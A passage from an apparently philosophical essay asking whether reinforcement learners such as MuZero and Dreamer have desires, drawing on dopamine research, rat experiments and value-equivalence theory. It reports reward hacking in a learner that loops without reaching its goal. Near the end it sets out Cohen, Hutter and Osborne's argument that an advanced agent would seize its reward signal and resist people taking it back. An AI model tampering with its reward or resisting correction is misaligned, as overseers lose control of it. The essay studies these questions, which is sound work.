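The positive error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, and all of it comes from the jump in value. The reward predictor correctly outputs 0 for that step, since the light brings no juice. If the learning signal were just the reward received at a step minus the reward predicted for that step, it would be 0 when the light came on. The Rescorla–Wagner model, an older theory of conditioning, has a similar limitation. Starkweather and Uchida point out that it cannot represent timing within a trial, and so would not necessarily capture the response to the cue.

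This makes the value function a better fit for Pober's condition. With a value function, the light serves as the basis for a learning signal because it predicts juice. Similarly, a high value from Dreamer's critic can strengthen an imagined action before any reward arrives.

However, Pober describes expected reward in two ways. He calls it reward expected "at the next moment", or in the very near future, which sounds like a reward predictor. He also writes that the reward system tries to predict reward as far ahead as it can, which is much more like a value function. With the discount factor of 0.997 that MuZero uses for Atari games, a reward about 230 steps away still counts for half as much as an immediate one. The monkey experiment requires the longer-range prediction, because the light comes on before the monkey has reached for the lever.

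MuZero's reward predictor does anticipate reward, but only by one step. It takes the current latent state and an action as input, so it could output 1 for "hand on the lever" and "press" before any juice arrived. It would respond to the last sign of juice but not to earlier ones. Dreamer's predictor does not do even this much, since its input is the latent state that the agent has just reached. It scores the situation in which the juice has arrived, which is P itself and not a cue for it. (The distinction can be a fine one. Pober suggests that for the monkeys even the arrival of the juice was a cue, because the real reward was drinking it.)

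The value function has its own weakness, since its output does not identify which reward is expected. A value of 0.9 for the light could reflect expected juice, grapes or points. Without a world model, the program need not represent juice until the juice arrives, so it is hard to see how its response to the light could be a desire for juice in particular. Pober requires a link between Q and P inside the system, and a number attached to Q is not obviously such a link.

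A program can form an expectation that reaches far ahead by using a world model to chain one-step predictions together. Starting from the light, the world model can predict the reach and then the juice, and the reward predictor can score each step. The discounted total from the light is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as the value function's output. Dreamer trains its policy on totals of this kind. Used this way, the reward predictor helps make the light a basis for learning, and the program also represents what the light leads to. The expectation here belongs to the world model and the reward predictor together.

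Brains may also combine the two kinds of expectation. *Model-based predictions for dopamine* (Langdon, Sharpe and colleagues, 2017) reviews findings that model-based computations influence dopamine responses. The findings suggest that the errors dopamine neurons signal reflect not only how much reward an expected outcome will bring but also other features of that outcome. If so, the part of the brain that predicts reward is less like a bare value function than the temporal-difference formula suggests, and it better fits Pober's requirement of an internal link.

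The revised theory can explain how the version of MuZero that plays Go might have desires even though it has no working reward predictor. Its value function responds to promising positions because such positions have led to wins. But its search does not recognise the end of a game, so on a strict reading of Pober's condition, it has cues but does not represent what they signal. If it is enough that the value function learned from wins, this version of MuZero could want to win.

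### The timing argument applied to programs

The timing argument leads to different conclusions for MuZero and Dreamer. The predicted rewards and leaf values in MuZero's search are expectations of reward that are active before the reward arrives and cause the action. MuZero's Atari player therefore fits the argument very well, through both its reward predictor and its value function.

Dreamer uses neither its reward predictor nor its critic when it plays the real game. Its policy is active before the reward arrives and causes the action without computing how much reward to expect. So even if the third premise is true of brains, it does not leave expectation as the only candidate for desire in Dreamer.

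Pober could say that Dreamer acts out of habit and has no occurrent desires while it plays. But Dreamer's critic and reward predictor still satisfy much of his condition for standing desires, since they make cues the basis for learning during practice. Dreamer would then have standing desires that become active only when it practises in imagination. A defender of Arpaly and Schroeder could therefore doubt the fifth step of the argument, because if a desire can shape behaviour entirely through earlier learning, it need not be active when the agent acts.

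Unlike the original theory, the revised theory does not require a desire to determine how rewarding something is. Homer could want the chocolate even if his system were wrong about how rewarding it is. Having to match an outside reward signal therefore does not disqualify a reward predictor. But the theory still requires P to be rewarding in its own right. It defines desire as an expectation of reward, and relies on something else to make P a reward.

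In the first two versions of Dreamer, predicted reward replaces received reward in the policy's learning, so it is hard to say what that something else would be. If predicted reward makes P a reward for the policy, then the critic estimates expected reward and the predictor, despite its name, provides the reward itself. If only the reward signal can make P a reward, then the predictor also estimates expected reward, as the critic does, but only for one step at a time.

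## When the prediction and the reward come apart

An agent that pursues the reward signal and an agent that pursues its own predictions of that signal behave alike as long as the predictions are accurate. Testing which one a program follows therefore requires cases where the prediction and the reward differ. They can differ because the predictor is wrong, but also because a reward has stopped coming or something familiar has changed in value.

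### A wrong predictor that is still learning

Suppose the agent that could go left or right in MuZero's search gets a total value of 3.3 for going right. The search values going left at its predicted reward plus 1.8, so it ranks left above right whenever that predicted reward is above 1.5. The game gives 1 point for going left, which makes left really worth 2.8, but the predictor outputs 2, so the search values left at 3.8. Early in training, the agent follows the prediction and goes left on 92% of its moves, even though right is worth more.

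Each time the agent goes left, it receives 1 point, and training lowers the prediction toward 1. If each visit closes a tenth of the gap, the prediction falls from 2 to 1.9, then to 1.81, and after seven visits to 1.48. The search then switches to right.

An underestimate lasts much longer than an overestimate because it steers the agent away from, rather than towards, the reward signal that would correct it. Suppose the game gives 2 points for going left and the predictor outputs 1. The search now wrongly favours right, and the agent goes left on only 8% of its moves. Seven visits to the left would again be enough to correct the prediction, but they take about 88 moves. Meanwhile, the policy learns to go right, which makes visits to the left even rarer.

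Real programs are slower to correct their predictions because they also train on old experience. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues had MuZero keep its latest 125,000 sequences of 200 moves, or 25 million moves. Suppose a pellet worth 1 point stops giving points, and nothing on the screen marks the change. When half of the stored pellets date from after the change, the best-fitting prediction is still a little under 0.5. If training samples the stored moves evenly, the prediction reaches 0 only when the games from before the change have dropped out.

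MuZero and Dreamer also respond to a corrected predictor at different speeds. MuZero's search uses the new predictions at the next move, although its leaf values may still reflect the old rewards. Dreamer chooses actions without its predictor, so its policy still reflects the old predictions until further training in imagination changes it, which won't happen if engineers have switched off training.

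In both programs, behaviour follows the predicted reward at first and the actual reward signal later. Similarly, a person who falsely believes a café is open will act on that belief until experience corrects it. These cases favour the view that the predictor only forecasts reward, because the reward signal eventually determines behaviour as long as the signal continues and the agent keeps encountering it.

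### Mistakes that planning finds

Prediction errors do more harm than their average suggests when an agent chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose ten actions all bring a reward of 0, and the predictor is off by 1 on each, with overestimates and underestimates equally likely and independent. The errors cancel out on average, but the probability that at least one action is overestimated is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%, so the agent almost always expects 1 and gets 0. The more actions a planner compares, the more likely it is that the highest prediction is an overestimate.

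Some results from MuZero fit this pattern. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program more time to search than it had in training. In Go, its learned model did as well as a perfect simulator, even in searches 100 times longer than those it had trained with. In Atari, where it had trained with 50 simulations per move, scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and even declined a little. The researchers suggest that the Atari model was less accurate. The experiment does not show whether the reward predictor caused the difference. The Go version has no working reward predictor, but errors in the latent states or the value function would have had the same effect.

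An agent that keeps playing will eventually discover the errors its planning exploits, because its plans lead it to states where the predicted reward is too high. If it receives no further reward signal, nothing stops it from exploiting those errors indefinitely.

### When the reward stops

Children keep doing much of what their parents have praised them for, even when their parents aren't there. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models this with a learner that keeps a predictor of its caregiver's rewards. The learner moves around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles and one green square. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045, but turning on the spot has no penalty. A caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square, and leaves after 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps each.

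As expected, an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped reaching the green square after the caregiver left. Each step forward still carried a penalty of 0.045, and no reward offset it, so the learner did best by turning on the spot.

The second learner stored the caregiver's rewards and used them to train a network that predicts the reward for an action in a given state. What it learned from at each step was

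U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ the predicted reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the predicted reward takes over when the caregiver leaves. Over ten runs, this learner went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The predictor could also teach the learner new behaviour. In another test, the learner practised with one obstacle while the caregiver was there, then alone with five obstacles for 6,000 episodes. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much reward the caregiver would have given it on 100 new grids. The learner did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and not significantly worse than one that still received the caregiver's real rewards, though with ten runs they could have missed a small difference. The predictor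 can be right about an unfamiliar grid before the policy is, because it only has to score one step, while the policy has to get a whole sequence right.

Unlike MuZero and Dreamer, this learner uses a standard model-free method and has no world model. That is partly an advantage for the reward theory. The predictor scores steps the learner has actually taken, so the difficulty about hypothetical steps doesn't arise.

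### Does the predictor now pass the test of independence?

The independence requirement was that a state's contribution to learning must not depend on its continued association with something else. After the caregiver leaves, the predictor contributes to learning for thousands of episodes without being paired with the caregiver's reward. The learner keeps acting in its environment, unlike Dreamer 4 in its third training phase. The program sets P to 0 to mark the caregiver's absence.

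The predictor keeps predicting reward at the green square only because the program treats the caregiver's absence as missing information. If the program had instead recorded a reward of 0 at every step and kept training the predictor, the predictor would have learned to predict no reward there. The learner would then have stopped going to the square, though somewhat later than an ordinary learner. The same applies to a rat whose cheese stops coming, since it notices each time that there is no cheese.

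So the same network can pass or fail the test, depending on which rewards the program trains it on. The theory can accept this, though it may seem to make independence a technicality, because the theory identifies desires with the way a creature is organised, and how a creature updates its rewards is part of its organisation. People still find sugar rewarding when it stops being good for them, presumably because nothing in the brain retrains that response based on sugar's effects on health. The learner's predictor seems to meet the requirement in the same way once the caregiver has gone.

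Authority is harder to settle. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the experiment with a predictor trained on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the learner collected more and more predicted reward but reached the green square less and less often. In one example, it moved in loops without ever reaching the square. They call this reward hacking, which means scoring high on a stand-in for the real goal.

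The predictor is plainly wrong by the caregiver's standard, but the learner receives nothing that could reveal the error, so its behaviour follows the prediction for as long as it keeps learning. We could describe the learner as wanting to go round in loops, or as having a false belief about what its caregiver would reward and no means of correcting it. The first description has some support, because no process in the learner still uses the gap between its predictions and the caregiver's rewards as an error signal, and only the predictor's history still makes its output a prediction of those rewards.

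Another of their experiments shows how such a predictor can turn a means into an end. The learner had to move a boulder so that a second player could reach a goal, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when the player got there. The learner went on helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might more naturally have given the reward as soon as the boulder was out of the way. The learner would then have come to treat moving boulders as the goal, because the predictor records how much reward followed a step but cannot record that the reward was for the sake of something else. On the reward theory, the timing of the reward could turn an instrumental good into the object of an intrinsic desire.

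### One world model, several predictors

Engineers can also make the prediction and the reward differ by replacing only the predictor in the world model. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues did this in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) with Plan2Explore, an agent built on Dreamer. The agent first explores for about 1,000 episodes without any reward signal, controlling a simulated body from camera images. The researchers give it a task only afterwards.

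While it explores, the agent trains its policy on a reward that it computes itself. Five small networks each predict features of the next image, and the reward for a step is the variance of their predictions. If they predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for some feature, the variance is 0.1. As the agent gathers experience of a situation, the five predictions move towards the same value and the variance falls towards 0, so the policy learns to go somewhere less familiar. This also happens when the outcome is random, because the predictions all approach its average, so the agent doesn't keep returning to noise.

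This exploration reward falls because the situation has become familiar, whereas the predicted reward for a pellet that no longer brings points falls because the prediction was wrong. Sekar and colleagues derive the exploration reward as an approximation to the information the agent would gain, so it could be an inaccurate estimate of that, but the program never checks it against a reward signal or anything else. It therefore comes closer than a reward predictor to having the authority that the reward theory requires. It is less clear that the agent wants novelty, since the program can calculate the disagreement without representing any situation as new.

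In the second phase, the researchers supply a reward function for a task such as standing, walking, running or flipping. The program uses it to label its stored experience, trains a new reward predictor on the labels, and trains a new policy and value function in imagination, keeping the same world model. In the zero-shot tests, the agent then attempts the task without having practiced it in the environment. Sekar and colleagues tested 20 tasks with three runs each. Plan2Explore outperformed earlier methods of exploring without reward and came close to a Dreamer agent that had received the task's rewards throughout. In further tests, a few episodes with real rewards made it competitive with agents trained on the task from the start.

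These tests show that the world model does not determine what the agent will pursue. The simulated body learns to stand with one reward predictor and to run with another. Similarly, two people with the same beliefs may act differently because they want different things. If the researchers trained the predictor on labels for running but scored the agent on standing, the agent would run, and in a zero-shot test it would receive no reward signal that could change this. Still, the labels came from the researchers' reward function, so the relay objection applies to the new predictors as much as to the old ones.

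In *Fractional Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sasso, Sabatelli and Wiering (2021) instead moved parts of a trained reward predictor to a new task and kept training it on real rewards. They first trained a single Dreamer agent on two, three or four tasks at once for 2 million steps, then transferred its parts to an agent that had 1 million steps to learn a different task. The new agent received nearly all of the old world model. For the last layer of the reward predictor and of the value function, they started from random weights and added one fifth of each old weight. They reasoned that if they transferred the old weights in full, the agent would first have to unlearn the rewards of the earlier tasks.

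The table gives the average score per episode over the last 100,000 steps.

| New task | After two earlier tasks | After three | After four | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,820 | 2,615 | 2,276 | 2,264 |
| Hopper | 2,535 | 8,274 | 2,507 | 2,241 |
| Walker | 2,214 | 963 | 733 | 547 |
| Pendulum | 874 | 884 | 878 | 883 |
| Double pendulum | 1,438 | 1,531 | 1,481 | 1,366 |
| Ant | 2,021 | 1,899 | 1,556 | 2,463 |

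The transfer usually helped, although each kind of agent had only three runs and the highest score, 8,274, has a standard deviation of 4,649. It hurt performance with the four-legged ant. After a million steps with the right rewards, the agents that had inherited parts from other tasks still performed worse than the one trained from scratch. Sasso and colleagues think the ant's movements and rewards were too different from those of the other bodies. The effects of old predictions may therefore persist through many corrections, but the reward predictor is not necessarily responsible, because the world model and the value function were transferred too.

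They kept almost all of the old world model but discarded most of the predictor's last layer because it would be wrong about the new task. That is a sensible way to treat a forecast, but not a desire. Someone who moves to a new country, for example, has to revise their expectations about the buses but has no such reason to stop wanting coffee.

### Rats that suddenly approached a cue for salt

In all of these cases, an agent whose rewards have changed can find out only by receiving new rewards or new labels. Rats can sometimes do without either. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with a metal lever that came out of the wall with a sound. Each time, a tube then squirted salt solution into the rat's mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar solution, and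 a third lever signalled nothing. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who studied addiction with Berridge.)

After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. The experimenters then gave them injections that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the lever came out again without any salt. The rats went to it on its first appearance that day, and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the attraction partly reversed, although they had not tasted such strong salt since the day of the test.

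If the rats had relied on a stored value for the lever, they would have stayed away from it, since every squirt of salt so far had been disgusting. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, add that a world model would not have been enough either. A rat could use a world model to predict that salt will follow the lever, but if it then judged such strong salt by past experience, it would still expect the salt to be disgusting.

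On their analysis, the rat has to predict which outcome is coming as well as how good it will be. Otherwise, it could not have changed its behaviour towards the salt lever alone. It must then work out what that outcome is worth in its present bodily state. In a simplified form, with m for the bodily state,

V(lever, m) = Σ p(outcome | lever) · r(outcome, m)

The rat has learned the probabilities p from the pairings. Suppose that salt always follows the lever, and that r(salt, m) is −1 when sodium is normal and +1 when it is short. The value of the lever then goes from −1 to +1 as soon as the rat's state changes, without the rat learning anything new about the lever. Dayan and Berridge state that, for this to happen, the brain must be able to supply r(salt, m) in the new state without first learning it there. In 2014 nobody had a full account of how it does so. They mention that rats can revalue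 salt cues even after their neocortex has been removed, which suggests that the mechanism is fairly basic and perhaps built in.

Some of a rat's behavior is less flexible. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier experiments in which sodium-deprived rats failed to perform actions that would have earned them salt until they had tasted salt while sodium-deprived. Rats seem to recalculate the value of a cue but rely on remembered values for some of their actions.

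A change in bodily state can also alter the learning signal itself. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, measured dopamine in rats that had learned to associate a cue with food. Once the rats had eaten their fill, the cue triggered less dopamine release, without any new pairings of cue and food. This finding is weaker than the one about salt, because the rats had presumably been full before and could have learned what food is worth to them when full.

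The revised reward theory has trouble explaining the salt experiment. Pober's reward system calculates expected reward from the values it has recorded, and these rats had recorded only bad values for strong salt. So the system should not have predicted a reward, and the rats should not have wanted the salt. Pober could reply that the calculation takes the body's present state into account. That seems right, but something must then determine what salt is worth in a state the rat has never been in, and this looks more like constituting a reward than predicting one. The original theory explains the result more easily. The rats were organised all along so that salt would be rewarding if they ran short of sodium, and the injections made them short of it.

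### Working out a reward and recalling one

AlphaZero is more like the rats than MuZero is in one respect. Its search has the rules of the game, so it gets the right result whenever a line of play reaches the end, even if it has never seen that position. MuZero can use the rules only to exclude illegal moves from the current position.

Suppose the chess authorities decided to count stalemate, which is now a draw, as a win for the player who forces it. A programmer could change the relevant line in AlphaZero's simulator, and at the next move the search would score every stalemate it reached as a win. MuZero has no such line to change, so it would have to play games under the new rule and train on the results. Until then, it would continue to treat stalemates as draws.

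AlphaZero has an advantage only when its search can reach the end of the game. In other positions it relies on a value function learned under the old rule, so early in a game it would play much as before. Dayan and Berridge describe a similar shortcut in which the brain recomputes the next reward but uses stored values for everything after it.

A reward predictor computes its output anew each time rather than simply recalling past rewards, and it can be right about situations that are new to it, as when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner faced five obstacles for the first time. But its output for a new situation is a generalisation from past rewards, so when a change makes those rewards misleading, the output will be misleading too. AlphaZero's rules, by contrast, give the right result however different the position is from earlier ones.

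The comparison with rats is imperfect because a programmer has to rewrite AlphaZero's rule, whereas the injections may have changed only the input to the rats' rule. A simple remedy for MuZero and Dreamer might therefore be to give the reward predictor the state of the body as an input.

### Bodily state as an input

Consider the simplest possible predictor of this kind. For a mouthful of salt, it outputs

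r = a + b × sodium

where training sets the numbers a and b. Throughout training, sodium is at its normal level of 1 and the salt brings a reward of −1. The predictor fits these data perfectly as long as a + b = −1, but many pairs of numbers meet that condition.

| a | b | Output at normal sodium (1) | Output with no sodium (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| −3 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

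Only the second predictor would send the agent to the salt lever on the first day of shortage, and nothing in the training data favours it over the others. A neural network has many more parameters, so it can fit the same data in even more ways. The extra input is therefore not enough by itself to make the agent go to the lever.

The input does help once the agent has experienced the other state. If training also includes days without sodium on which salt brought +1, only a = 1 and b = −2 will fit. The predictor will then output the right number as soon as sodium runs out again, before the agent has tasted any salt that day. So the input removes the difference between program and rat for bodily states that the agent has already been in, but the rats in the experiment were in theirs for the first time.

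To reproduce that, a designer has to build in something about what the body needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a model that does this with a drive function, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10, a mouthful of salt adds 3, and the reward is the amount by which the mouthful brings the body closer to the ideal. At a level of 10, the salt takes the body to 13 and the reward is −3. At a level of 5, it takes the body to 8 and the reward is +3. An agent that has learned that the lever is followed by salt can calculate the reward of +3 without ever having been short of sodium.

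The *Reward Bases* model instead learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights each one by the animal's current need. When an animal has had enough of one food, the weight for that food drops, so the value of its cue changes on the first trial.

Both models use two parts to do the work that MuZero and Dreamer leave to a single predictor. A learned part predicts what is coming, such as a mouthful of salt, and a part fixed by the designer determines how rewarding that is given the body's current state. On the reward theory, the roles of the two parts are then fairly easy to distinguish, because the fixed part helps make salt a reward while the learned part only predicts salt. In MuZero and Dreamer, the counterpart of the fixed part is the code that awards points, which belongs to the environment, and the predictor has to learn from examples what that code will award.

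## What the predicted reward is about

A desire is for something. In a video game where picking up a key brings 1 point, the reward predictor learns to output 1 for the step on which the agent picks up the key. If this helps give the agent a desire, the desire could be for the key or for the point, meaning the arrival of the number 1 in the program. The key and the point have always come together, so the agent's behaviour in the game cannot show which one it desires.

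The representation requirement is that the state take a representation of P as input. This seemed easy to meet when P could be anything, but it is harder if P has to be picking up the key, because the latent state must then represent the key. MuZero's training does not directly require this.

### Two rooms that pay alike

MuZero trains its world model to predict rewards, values and policies. A model can do that perfectly and still leave out much of the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this point in exact terms. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update of a state s is

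Tv(s) = the average of r + γv(s′)

where the average covers the actions π might choose in s and the states s′ they might lead to. Two models are value equivalent, relative to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a corridor has a red door leading to a room with a key and a blue door leading to a room with a coin. Picking up either object earns the agent 1 point and ends the game. The update is 1 + γ × 0 = 1 for either door, so a model with one latent state for both rooms predicts rewards and values as well as a model with a separate state for each. An agent with the one-state model would play perfectly, but it would represent the key and the coin at most as something worth a point, with nothing to distinguish them.

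If the key also opens a chest worth 5 points on the next step, and γ = 0.9, the red door is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the blue door is still worth 1. A model that merges the rooms must now be wrong about the value of at least one door, so training will tend to separate the rooms. A value-equivalent model needs to distinguish two things only when they lead to different rewards.

How much a model can leave out depends on the policies and functions for which it must be accurate. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it, and that only a perfect model is accurate for all possible policies and functions. In a world with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, the table of transition probabilities can vary in 360 independent ways. At most 10 × (40 − 2 × 5) = 300 of these remain if the model must be accurate for 2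 policies and 5 functions, and none remain with 4 policies and 10 functions. Both counts assume that none of the policies or functions is a mixture of the others.

Grimm and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, since a network of limited size should not use its capacity on details that make no difference to planning. They argue that value equivalence explains some of MuZero's success. A sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), connects the principle to the loss MuZero minimises. But this freedom is a problem for the reward theory, because a detail that makes no difference to planning may be what a desire is supposed to be for.

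### How accurate MuZero's model is

MuZero may not achieve even value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Starting from situations the agents had reached in play, the researchers ran the same sequences of actions through the learned model and the real game, then compared the discounted sums of predicted and real rewards. This comparison leaves out the value function, so it measures how well the model predicts reward.

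The errors were close to zero for short sequences of the actions the agents tended to take, and grew with sequence length. The longest sequences were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, no longer than those used to train the model. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two games. The errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

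He and colleagues then had the agents plan using only predicted rewards, replacing the value function with random simulated play. Without the policy to guide it, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy, the search did better, partly because the policy kept it to actions whose rewards the model could predict, but planning in Breakout still never beat the policy alone. The researchers caution that their results may not hold for MuZero variants with extra training objectives, such as EfficientZero.

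These errors show that a predicted reward can't be about just whatever it matches. If the predictor outputs 1 when the agent imagines walking into an unfamiliar wall, it has presumably made a mistake about the wall. An account of content has to explain what would make that output a mistake.

### Looking for the ball

Researchers can check what a latent state contains by training a decoder to redraw the screen from it. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) did this for five games. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the redrawn boards were accurate for the kinds of positions the agent had met late in training. In the Atari games, the outlines mostly matched, but small moving objects were less accurate, with blurry ghosts in Ms. Pacman and no ball in Breakout.

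The pictures got worse when the dynamics function predicted ahead without new observations. In the Atari games they stayed close to the real ones for about five steps, the number MuZero was trained to predict ahead, and then diverged. In the board games they stayed much more accurate over long sequences.

MuZero's latent states probably include the ball, which is central to Breakout, even though the decoder doesn't draw it. The agent with the decoder averaged about 359 points, against 383 for one without, and it could hardly have done this without keeping track of the ball. The decoder probably omits the ball because it covers only a few of the picture's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the reconstruction error.

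A good picture would not prove much about ordinary MuZero either, because the decoder's errors helped shape the latent states during training. When Hamrick and colleagues added a similar decoder, MuZero played about as well as before, but its model became more faithful to the game. This suggests that the usual training leaves out some of what is on the screen, with little effect on how well MuZero plays.

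*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plots the latent states for MountainCar, a task in which a car has to get up a steep hill. States with similar values lie close together. This grouping could mean that the latent states represent only how promising a situation is. It could equally reflect the car's position and speed, because situations with similar values in MountainCar are also only a few moves apart.

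### What Dreamer's latent states keep

DreamerV3 is trained to reconstruct its observations, which encourages it to represent the key and the coin differently even if they yield the same reward. The survey *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) states more generally that one environment allows many different latent states, depending on what the designer trains them for. It adds that latent states shaped by reward may lose information that a new task would need.

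A model that learns by redrawing the scene can still lose what matters from its latent state. *MuDreamer* reports a test with simulated bodies in which videos of cars replaced the plain background. DreamerV3 redrew the background but not the body. Its average score over 20 tasks was 83.6, against 517.0 for MuDreamer, which does not learn by redrawing. On catching a ball in a cup, the scores were 27.9 and 904.5.

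MuDreamer's latent states learn from predicting rewards, values, whether the episode will continue, and which action the agent just took. The researchers also added a decoder for inspection only. Its errors did not affect the latent states, so this is a fairer test than the one on MuZero. The decoder redrew the body clearly against a blurred background, and with plain backgrounds it redrew the scene easily. So a program can learn to represent an object without being trained to draw it. Rewards alone were not enough to do this well, though. Without the value and action predictions, MuDreamer's average score on the plain tasks fell from 784.7 to 505.4.

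*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) separates the two jobs further. Its world model learns without any task reward, and a detached reward predictor then learns to predict reward from the latent states without changing them. Reward starts to shape the world model only if the agent goes on to practise the task. Such a program could represent the key before the key had any value to it. This comes closer than DreamerV3 does to the separation that Schroeder describes in animals.

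### What a state has the job of tracking

Even if the latent state carries information about the key, it also carries information about the pixels that changed when the agent picked up the key and about the point the agent will soon receive. Something else has to determine which of these the state represents.

According to teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from a history of selection or learning. In the standard example, which Tan gives, cells in a frog's eye fire when a small black object passes, and the frog snaps at it. Snapping at such objects fed the frog's ancestors only because the objects were usually food. On the version of the theory that Tan prefers, due to Nicholas Shea, the firing therefore represents food rather than small black objects, and a frog that snaps at a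 lead pellet has made a mistake.

Tan applies Shea's theory to a program that learns to balance a pole on a cart. Under this theory, the program must meet three conditions for its internal states to have content. First, it must bring about some outcome in varied circumstances, which it does by righting the pole whichever way it tips. Second, a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback must explain this success, and here learning does. Third, the program's internal states must correlate with conditions in the world, and the program must use those correlations to succeed. Tan concludes that the program's estimate of an action's value represents the average payoff of that action, and that the difference between received and expected reward is both a report of that gap and an instruction to change the estimate. Tan also concludes that the program itself makes r, the reward it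 receives, a reward.

This last conclusion fits poorly with the first condition. The outcome that shows the program is a representing system is an upright pole, but the program constitutes a number as a reward. If we reason about r as Shea reasons about the frog, r might represent that the pole is upright, since learning from r produces good balancing only because r correlates with an upright pole.

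Natural selection favoured frogs that tracked food, because those that snapped at pellets went hungry. The program's learning has no comparable check. If someone disconnected r from the pole and sent the program a 1 whenever the cart hit a wall, the program would learn to hit walls, and only the engineers would object. Whether r is about the pole therefore depends on whether we consider the program's learning, which preserved whatever raised r, or the engineers' reason for choosing that r, which was to keep the pole up.

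In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) holds that when learning preserves a feature of a system because of its effects, the feature has the function of producing those effects. Training preserves a reward predictor's weights because they bring its output close to the reward signal. On this view, the predictor's function is to match the signal, so an output of 1 for the unfamiliar wall is a mistake because no point would follow.

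On Butlin's account, a system can have a function without having a goal, which requires learning to produce outputs for what they make possible later. AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, has no goals because the label it gives one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. Butlin says reinforcement learners have goals, including those that plan with a learned model, such as R-Max. R-Max keeps one table of the states it expects to follow each action and another of expected rewards, and uses both to search ahead. The goal of such systems is greater reward over an episode.

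MuZero's reward predictor learns from correct answers, as AlexNet does, so by itself it has a function but no goal. The whole agent has the goal of greater reward, and the predictor serves that goal. This seems to favour the view that predicted reward is about the reward signal. But Butlin says that his paper is not about representation, and that goals in his sense differ from what a person has in mind when acting. An animal's traits can exist because they helped its ancestors to reproduce, without the animal wanting offspring. Similarly, learning could shape an agent to get more reward without making it want reward as such.

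In Schroeder's reward theory of desire, the representation that goes into the reward system determines what the desire is for, and the size of the reward determines only how rewarding that thing is. If Juan's brain registers a reward of 0.6 when his partner smiles, he wanted the smile, not the 0.6. By the same reasoning, the latent state would determine what Dreamer desires, and the predicted reward would determine how strongly. If the latent state represents picking up the key, the desire would be for picking up the key. It would be for the reward number only if the latent state represented that number's arrival.

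Many Atari games show the score on the screen. If picking up a key earns points, the latent state could represent the key, the score going up, or both. Either one would allow the predictor to output the right reward.

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that this ambiguity is very general. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward signal. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera records.

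The hypotheses predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it. If the agent puts the paper there, it receives a reward of 1, which refutes the box hypothesis. This result is almost certain, because the agent's only evidence about its reward is the signal it has just altered.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward signal, and would then have reason to stop people from taking it back. They rely on six assumptions, which in slightly simplified form are these:

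1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
5. If no theoretical argument shows that something is impossible, an agent with enough options can probably do it.
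6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable ones at a game, if winning is possible.

The second and fourth assumptions make it rational to test even an unlikely hypothesis. For example, an agent might give the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%. If controlling the camera would gain 40 points when the hypothesis is true, and the test loses 0.1 points, the expected gain is 0.4 points, four times the loss.

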